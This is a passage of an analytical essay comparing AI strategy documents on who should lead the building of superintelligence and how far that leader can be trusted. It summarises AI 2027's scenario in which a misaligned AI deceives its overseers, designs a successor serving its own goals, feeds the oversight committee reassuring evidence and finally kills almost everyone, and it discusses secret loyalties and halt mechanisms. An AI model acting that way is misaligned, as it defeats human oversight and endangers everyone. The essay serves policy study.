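# Who Would Lead Advanced AI, and How Far Strategy Documents Trust Them

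## The question of who leads, and why the answer matters

Since 2024, researchers and former employees of AI companies have published essays, scenarios and institutional designs about how people might build AI far more capable than today's, and who would control it. Most of these documents have a leading actor, meaning the government, company or group of states that their authors expect or want to build the most advanced AI first. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, the US government leads. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, a private company leads. Other documents propose a group of states, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite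 system.

The documents also disagree about whether one or very few projects should build and control advanced AI (concentration) or many separate actors should (diffusion). Much of that disagreement comes from the choice of leader. An author who trusts the leading actor can welcome concentration, while one who doesn't will want that actor to have rivals, partners or inspectors.

### What the leading actor would build

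Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary a little. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

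Developers train such systems rather than program them line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. The file of finished weights is the AI, so anyone who copies it has the AI without paying to train it, which is why spies matter so much in these documents. In AI 2027, China steals the leading American model early in 2027.

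Training can also produce a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. A company can write down how its model should behave and train the model on the document, but it cannot inspect the model to confirm that the training worked. The fictional company in *AI 2027* rewards its AI mostly for succeeding at hard tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the process cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. The AI ends up with whatever goals score best. If it is capable enough, it may behave well in tests but badly once people depend on it. At worst, the result is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's definition of the term: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely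 costly or impossible.

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that begins once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure its speed with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. In their scenario, the multiplier is 4 when AI surpasses the best human coders, 25 when it surpasses the best human AI researchers, and 2,000 at superintelligence. They also imagine rival companies three to nine months behind the leader. At a multiplier of 25, a three-month head start equals 75 months of progress at the ordinary pace, or a little over six years. This figure overstates the leader's advantage, because better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power, and because research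 that runs 25 times faster also reaches diminishing returns 25 times sooner.

How close any of this is remains a matter of judgement. Anthropic, one of the leading US companies, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code. People still chose most of the problems, and the company wrote that AI able to design its own successor had not arrived and was not inevitable. A month earlier, Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, had told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he thought such a system was more likely than not by the end of 2028. Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress to 2030 might slow, hold its pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

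### Why being first could bring decisive power

A lead in technology is far from power over everyone else, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that such a lead could produce that power. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions and which principles it will follow. By default, the project's governing board makes the final decision, and so controls the AI and the later systems that the AI helps build. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project reaches superintelligence well before anyone else. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building their own superintelligence. This position is called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to permit complete domination of the world. It would be up to the project whether to give that power away, for instance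 by publishing the weights.

Each step of the argument is conditional. It assumes that alignment works; if alignment fails, the AI holds the advantage and the board has none. The size of the advantage depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how far the project can go without outside suppliers such as chip factories. Bottlenecks might also slow progress, competitors might soon catch up, and existing governments might cope well. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. With stakes this large, that possibility is enough to make the leader's identity worth arguing about.

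The kind of leader also affects the odds that it ends up ruling. A company is the least likely to, because its own government has far more force and can watch it or take it over. A national government has nobody above it, although other countries might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips until it shared the weights. Even fewer outsiders could stop a consortium of governments. If outsiders can't restrain it, its safety depends on its members checking one another, which is awkward for people who regard the consortium as the safest choice.

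### Racing and unchecked power

If several projects are close to superintelligence, each has a reason to get there first, and testing, security and pauses all take time. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worry most about the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens catastrophe and a pause would be most useful. The turning point of AI 2027 comes in that period, when safety researchers want to shelve a model they suspect of working against them, but their evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay otherwise devoted to the risks of a single project, concedes that having more projects may also make it harder to agree on a common safety standard.

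Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can tell the difference. Governments can regulate several companies at once. For these reasons, Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger of the Western projects to reduce racing by less than one would think. A merger would also leave China in the race, and might prompt it to merge its own projects.

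If there is only one project and its leaders wrongly trust a misaligned model, there may be nobody outside with both the skill and the motive to catch the error. The leaders may also use the AI against everyone else, for example through a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition trained into an AI to serve one person or group against its official chain of command. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably install one undetected more easily, since fewer independent experts could expose it. The project would also lack the commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so the public would fall further behind, and it would be closer to the government, so power would be less divided between the two. Legal checks could reduce these risks, but Hadshar and Davidson have seen no adequate answer to what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had become powerful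 enough.

The size of each danger depends on more than the number of projects building advanced AI. Merging the American projects would pool their chips and might lengthen the lead over China, leaving more time to pause. But a government that merged them to beat China could find a pause harder to defend politically. The extra time helps only if whoever leads would use it well.

### Competence, accountability and aims

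Whether a leader in AI would use its lead well depends on its competence, accountability and aims. Competence is its ability to keep its AI secure, judge evidence of danger correctly and slow down when it should. Accountability is how far people outside its top ranks can see what it does, overrule it and remove the people in charge. Aims are what the people in charge want to use the AI for.

A leader can have one of these and lack another. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, finished its work within four years of the decision to launch a full-scale effort in December 1941. Congress and even the Vice President, as Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness*, did not know about it. So it had a great deal of competence and little accountability beyond the President. (Even the competence had a hole in it: Soviet spies got the design out.)

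The body that came before it did much worse. After Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. When the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the committee ignored the British report for months. Both efforts took place under the same President and the same constitution. A reader who learns that "the US government" would lead therefore learns something about who could remove the people in charge, but little about whether those people would do the job well.

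In the more hopeful of the two endings of AI 2027, a superintelligence obeys the Oversight Committee, the joint body of company executives and US officials that controls the leading AI. The committee holds power over the fate of humanity, and the outcome depends mostly on its aims. Things turn out well because it uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world, but the story would end in dictatorship if the committee had worse aims.

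Accountability is the part of trust that can make up for bad aims, because outsiders can replace people who turn out to want the wrong things. It can make up for incompetence only while mistakes can still be reversed. For example, a legislature could dismiss the head of a project that had lost control of a superintelligence, but this would not restore control.

### Predicting a leader and recommending one

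A document may predict who will lead, recommend who should, or do both. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the US government will end up running the effort to build AGI, whether people like it or not. Yet he also defends this government-led effort, which he calls the Project, as the only sane option. His prediction could be right and his recommendation wrong, or the reverse. The government might take over and run the effort badly, a possibility he takes seriously, or a government project might be the best choice and never happen.

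Forecasts can also decide a policy question indirectly. If a government takeover is coming anyway, arguing for several private projects seems pointless, and the only remaining question is how to carry out the takeover early and well. *AGI and World Government* argues similarly that a government would probably take over a private project anyway, in haste and without allies, so it is better to plan a multilateral one. Hadshar and Davidson deny that centralisation is inevitable, and anyone who agrees with them has to judge the Project on its merits.

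Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe AI 2027 as a forecast and say they don't recommend any of it, even the ending in which humans stay in control. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, including misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the AI's exact goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

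In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. The project gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Such low odds matter less for a recommendation than for a forecast, but readers will still want to know what to do in the other 80–95% of cases.

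Recommendations for groups of states to lead vary in strength. The philosopher William MacAskill designs such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he calls it the most desirable of the feasible proposals, though he is not confident of this, and his reservations include bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentration of power. In the Intelsat paper, he and Hadshar do not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach.

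| Document | Date | Authors | Leading actor | Prediction or recommendation | Verdict on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | US government, with merged AI companies | Both | In favour |
| *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* | December 2024 | Hadshar, Davidson | None assumed; compares one project with several | Tentative recommendation | Probably net bad, very uncertain |
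| *Intelsat as a Model* | March 2025 | MacAskill, Hadshar | US-led group of states | Offers a model for consideration | None |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean, Alexander | Private company, later under the Oversight Committee | Prediction | Expects it and treats it as a danger |
| *AGI and World Government* | January 2026 | Forethought | Coalition of democracies | Recommendation, if the first project could become a world government | Acceptable if governments share control |
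| *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* | January 2026 | MacAskill | Group of states | Recommendation, without confidence | One shared project, with concentration of power as a main worry |
| AI 2040 | July 2026 | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo | No single leader; companies in several countries under a US–China deal | Recommendation | Against |

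## A democratic government in charge: Situational Awareness

In *The Project*, one of the linked essays in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he almost never favours heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company convinced him to make an exception. Start-ups are good at turning research into products, but he doesn't think any of them could handle superintelligence.

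The exception depends on Aschenbrenner's premise that a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay before *The Project*, he compares superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War, which he uses to illustrate the value of a 20-to-30-year technological lead. In 1991 the American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that if superintelligence squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He expects superintelligence to defeat even nuclear deterrence, by locating hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and shooting down the rest.

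However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the case for the Project is much weaker, because a government has no special reason to run an industry whose products don't threaten its survival.

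### The form he expects

Aschenbrenner expects the Project to resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or else a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power, so it need not involve literal nationalisation. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site. He expects this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He would like it to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time to tighten security and get the merged lab working.

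Situational Awareness notes that this arrangement would give private companies an unusually large role in a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make components of American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The paper also expects companies to sell civilian versions of the technology once the danger has passed, much as Boeing went from building bombers to the 707.

The deadline has not quite passed, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, found that by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. The prediction looks weaker than it did in 2024, so the recommendation has to be justified independently of it.

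### Keeping the AI from foreign spies

Aschenbrenner comes close to saying that security alone is reason enough to put the government in charge. Spies could steal a model's weights or what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that let a company train a better model on the same chips. In the security essay of Situational Awareness, he estimates that these secrets are worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. In 2024 he thought protecting them was more urgent than protecting weights, because companies were already working out the key ideas, while the weights of their existing models were hardly worth stealing. He most fears that China could later steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. It could then start an explosion of its own, and the American lead would vanish.

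He did not think companies could prevent this. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, on which level 3 would stop a country like North Korea and level 4 would have some chance against the most capable states. It put itself at 0. He also cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the odds down to single digits would take more or less a government project. The government can vet staff intrusively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres and draw on the National Security Agency. Aschenbrenner admits that its own record is imperfect. (His list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.)

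All this makes a strong case for government protection but a weaker one for government command, because the state could guard private data centres without deciding what the companies train in them. Ordinary rules could also fix some of the problem. Aschenbrenner notes that a company whose security measures slow it by 10% loses ground to its rivals, even though the country would gain if they all accepted the delay. A binding standard for every company would remove that disadvantage without a merger.

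A merger also could not guarantee secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets can be defended, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. RAND, the research organisation whose work on protecting weights he recommends, later judged such insights far harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner's best example of a well-kept secret predates the full-scale bomb effort. In the autumn of 1940, Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a chain reaction, and after an argument his fellow physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published figure to check against, and turned to heavy water, which helped doom their project.

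### Who commands a superintelligence

Even if the weights are safe, somebody still has to tell the AI what to do. Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the staff's help, since AI would have replaced most of them. He compares leaving companies in charge to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal.

He calls his alternative a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who preferred institutions that had lasted to ones that somebody had just designed. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to. Courts, the constitution, the separation of powers and the refusal of generals to follow illegal orders have prevented this for a very long time. The AI companies' special governance structures collapsed, he writes, the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably means November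 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had him back within days.)

Aschenbrenner trusts institutions rather than the people who hold office, so he can say that the government should be in charge "regardless of the Administration". This assumes that courts, Congress and officers would restrain a bad president who has superintelligence about as well as they have restrained past presidents.

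His own description of superintelligence gives some reason to doubt that they could. He warns that a dictator whose soldiers and police were perfectly obedient robots would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts. The same robots would give an American president the same protection. Generals can refuse illegal orders because the orders pass through them, but they couldn't refuse orders that went directly to software. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that the AI itself would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But that would be a new institution, and Burke's argument doesn't support new institutions.

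None of this makes a chief executive the better choice, and Aschenbrenner only has to show that the Project is better than the alternatives. But he mostly compares it with companies that control superintelligence unsupervised. A government can also license, inspect and punish several companies without merging them. That would keep them all under elected authority and leave each with rivals able to expose its mistakes.

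Aschenbrenner wants more checks than the Manhattan Project had. Congress would be involved, partly because of the money, and in a footnote he suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. Confirmation would screen those officials before they started but would add no new way of removing them. Allies might restrain the Project more. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without both governments' consent. A similar pact with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would give foreign governments a formal veto. But Aschenbrenner wants the computing clusters built in the United States, so the allies' real leverage would come from what they could withhold, such as parts for making chips.

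### Deciding when to stop

Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. The latest alignment measurements look ambiguous, and there are signs that the next model might go wrong. Delaying its training by three months would give the researchers more confidence. Then an intelligence report arrives that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. He does not believe that regulators could settle a question like whether to delay by writing standards, and he expects companies to settle it under commercial pressure.

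A single merged project has the advantage that it could simply decide to slow down, while competing companies would all have to agree. Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that the Project would decide well, and he calls the government's competence perhaps the most important thing still undecided. He still prefers the government because he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best" than people recognise.

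Situational Awareness offers little evidence on how officials judge ambiguous technical data. Its main example of government action is the spring of 2020, when American leaders dismissed the coronavirus for weeks and then, almost at once, shut down the country and appropriated more than 10% of GDP. It calls the response late, crude and blunt. The episode shows that the government can raise enormous sums once officials are frightened, which matters for building data centres. But delaying a training run requires people who understand an early warning and act on it before everyone else is frightened, and the uranium committee of 1939 lacked such people.

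### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Aschenbrenner sees a wide lead as a safety measure, because the further ahead the Project is, the longer it can pause. He thinks the United States could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion and still come first if it led by two years, but would almost certainly race on without stopping if it led by only two months.

Situational Awareness calls the obvious alternative, a treaty to slow down, "fanciful". The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI brings total dominance, a country could gain everything by cheating, and each side will expect the other to try. The paper therefore recommends that the United States negotiate only once it is clear that it will win. It would then offer China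 and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence themselves.

The offer would require China to place great trust in the United States. Aschenbrenner does not think a treaty between equals could hold, yet he expects China to rely on the promise of a country that could by then disarm it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can outweigh their fear for survival, and this doubt applies equally to American and Chinese promises.

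The plan also depends on what the American government wants. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime, whereas the current Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance and has shown little concern for alignment. Courts and generals might stop a president from acting illegally, but they can't make him use up a hard-won lead on safety research, so this part of the plan can't hold "regardless of the Administration".

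### Building the missing safeguards

Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had thought about how to organise the Project. Two reports from 2025 took up the task.

Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, based *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They are gloomier than Aschenbrenner about espionage, because they believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. They are also much gloomier about the constitution. They think its checks "simply fall apart" in the face of superintelligence, and that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

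Harris and Harris therefore want new checks, modeled on those for nuclear weapons, in place before anyone needs them. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. People in the chain of command would undergo tests for signs of duress or foreign influence, and nobody could question a highly persuasive AI without someone else present. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. The project would also need to be able to halt if its security, its control over the AI or its oversight were failing. They acknowledge that checks take time in a race and that secrecy limits how many people could do the checking.

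Harris and Harris consider the Department of Energy the most likely owner of the project because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, didn't think the department would run such a project well from day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast. Harris and Harris would have company researchers build the AI, while officials would only supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control and the chain of command. The companies' spending is another reason to give them a large role. Harris and Harris cite an expected $300 billion of infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Under their design, companies would therefore share the lead with the government,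 and a lot would depend on whether officials understood what their contractors were doing.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines in more detail how a project would decide to stop, the question that troubled Aschenbrenner most. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable. In her design, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger can halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague has no contact with the AI while on duty, so that the AI can't talk them out of stopping. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The President can also order a halt, but has to go through the same colleague because the data centre has no outside connection.

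Restarting the project would be harder than stopping it. Before the project trained a large model, used it for its own research or gave it wider permissions, the researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. A supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts would have to accept it, and an act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By comparison, four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, which did not have to follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

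Her rules would change the answer to Aschenbrenner's dilemma by treating ambiguous measurements as a reason to stop and placing the burden of proof on those who want to continue. A single national project could apply such rules throughout, but it would still have a foreign rival, and she warns that fear of being overtaken could tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

She also proposes an audit team, protected channels for dissent, a separate group that only estimates risk, a division that follows foreign AI projects, limits on automated research, and a verification laboratory. Verification lets rivals confirm that the others are complying with an agreement without having to trust them, and having the tools ready would keep a treaty possible. But her proposals do more to make the leader competent than to hold it accountable. The board would rule only on technical safety, with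 no say in what the government did with a safe and obedient superintelligence, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside her scope.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also become more cautious about whom to trust with AI. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote along with his hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) still favours a lead for democracies but lists democracies themselves, and AI companies, among those who might abuse the power AI gives them. Aschenbrenner's remedy for a company with too much power is an elected government, which anyone who shares Amodei's concern about democracies can accept only with further limits on that government.

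### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman criticise the argument while granting its assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, China has strong reason to stop an American project before it finishes, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. The United States could avoid this danger if China hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres are too large. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Good security doesn't remove the problem either, because the United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the AI, and China has only force left if they can't.

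If the same premises hold, people are more likely to lose control of the AI. The advantage is decisive only if AI improves very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would catch up or step in. Sudden improvement also leaves the least time to develop new methods of control.

Aschenbrenner's pessimism about treaties treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

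| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

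The result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone and winning. If winning were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% sure of its rival. At 10 or above, holding back would never be the better choice, and Aschenbrenner would be right. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner risks a war, an AI it can't control, and the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner puts it high because he expects an American victory to protect freedom and pay for safety. So the quarrel about treaties turns largely on how much one trusts the winner. (China's view of a Chinese victory matters just as much, and neither side of the debate can do much about that.)

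Even a government that fears losing control might race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. A treaty would have to bring the Chinese risk below 10% to change that decision. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have since used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

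Verification is the weakest part of the case for holding back. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from commercial AI because it would need the largest data centres, though they admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make it harder to spot. Their expectation was reasonable in 2024, but the distinction is now less clear, because Claude, which writes most of Anthropic's code, is also the product Anthropic sells to the public. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware in the long run. Harris and Harris think the monitoring devices needed for an agreement with China are years away.

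The danger of war is easier to dispute. Rendall and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's opposition to racing, but doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless. They reason that politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war over it. An attack would be much more likely, they think, if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion, which is unfortunately also when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to pause for six months.

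In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a bid for dominance invites sabotage short of open war. They expect a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence to try to disable the rival's project, by cyberattack if possible and by physical attack if necessary. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

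Harris and Harris describe sabotage costing about $20,000 that could put data centres worth billions out of action for six months. That is a quarter of a two-year lead and three times a two-month lead. The project would then have to wait or move to a less secure site, where spies could more easily steal the weights. But the weaknesses that allow cheap attacks on today's data centres may also be cheap to fix (Harris and Harris estimate a few hundred thousand dollars for this one), and Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether cyberattacks could stop a determined state at all. If they couldn't, the threat of sabotage would not deter anyone, and the race would continue.

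Harris and Harris also give the best reply on the Project's behalf, which is that China would have just as much reason to sabotage a private company that was close to superintelligence, and the company would be easier to hit. That seems right, and it means that sabotage counts against racing to superintelligence under any leader and gives no particular reason to prefer companies to the government. But Harris and Harris weaken this reply by insisting that a national project must disrupt Chinese AI projects from its first day. A private company would be unlikely to do that, and the disruption would give China a grievance before anyone was close to superintelligence.

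### Whether the argument creates the rivalry it describes

Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort, though he did not claim that one existed. In November 2024, five months after his essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

Rendall and colleagues think that this kind of talk about a race could cause one. As they read the evidence in October 2026, China was not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. The American government has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip exports to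 China. But Chinese leaders would not welcome an "eternal 1991", and if they come to believe that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, they may decide that they have to race as well.

Those who think a race is already under way cite other evidence. Harris and Harris point to a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for prices, and to reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. Both are weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because they would also fit a country that wants a strong AI industry and doesn't want to lose its engineers.

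Aschenbrenner's better defence is that China will draw its own conclusions from what AI can do. If governments start taking AI seriously when they see it automating research and earning enormous revenues, his essays can have changed the timing only slightly. This is plausible, but a government can take AI seriously without trying to reach superintelligence first. China's choice may depend partly on whether it expects the United States to hold back. Better security at American labs would do little to change that expectation, since it protects the weights whatever China intends, but a public promise to win and then dictate terms is far more likely to change it.

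## A private company in charge: AI 2027

Aschenbrenner thinks it would be reckless to let a private company command superintelligence. In AI 2027, a company comes close to doing so, and the government takes a share of the control only in the last few months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. By August 2027, it has about 20% of the world's computing power for AI, and the other American companies together have 50%. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10% and is two months behind.

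### How the decision reaches ten people

For most of 2027, OpenBrain's executives make the important decisions. They keep the White House informed because it is one of the few institutions that could still stop them. In February, when they present a new model called Agent-2, someone in the administration suggests nationalising the company. The tech industry leaders advising the President warn that this would destroy what makes OpenBrain valuable, and he settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. In July the other American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

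Few other people know enough to object. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the development team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and the Chinese spies who have worked at OpenBrain for years. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British see nothing. In May the government demands security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their roles or their jobs because they might become whistleblowers. Aschenbrenner recommends strict vetting as a defence against espionage, but in this story it misses a spy and removes the people most likely to report a problem.

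By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing OpenBrain's research and guarding its network, while about ten people inside the secret part of the company work on alignment. These researchers come to suspect Agent-4 but fail to persuade the executives to shelve it.

In October somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign allies realise they have seen only glimpses of obsolete models. The White House now worries about misalignment, lost jobs, and a company whose aims may differ from the country's. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the joint Oversight Committee. Congress gets no seat on the committee, although it caused much of the pressure. The White House would also like to replace OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when the staff protest.

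The researchers ask the new committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would throw away a two-month lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise: more safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4, while work continues at almost full speed. The committee, which has ten votes, has a conflict of interest because, as the summary of AI 2027 points out, its executives and defence officials would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

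### Six votes to continue

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out how its AI should behave, retrains the model a little, and the warning signs disappear. The researchers who raised the alarm have nobody left to appeal to. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's, and the successor ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. Within months, senior officials depend on its advice. The armed forces come to rely on it too, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

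Pressure from China explains the committee's vote, but not what it does next. AI 2027 puts DeepCent three months behind in November, up from two. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them. The lead that was too short to allow a pause in October is now considered too promising to give up. Aschenbrenner could reply that three months is still a short lead, and that two years would feel different. But people who treat every lead as a reason to continue will not become more cautious as their lead grows.

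The committee's failure is one of competence. It had the memo and heard the case from those who wrote it, but it had too few independent experts to settle what the evidence meant, and those few were already relying on AIs to check other AIs. Better accountability could still have helped in October, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors think December 2027 is probably the last month when the people in their story have any plausible chance of regaining control.

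### Six votes to slow down

In the other ending, two of the six vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and fear of misalignment. The same leak and outcry come before both votes, so publicity makes the better decision possible but doesn't guarantee it.

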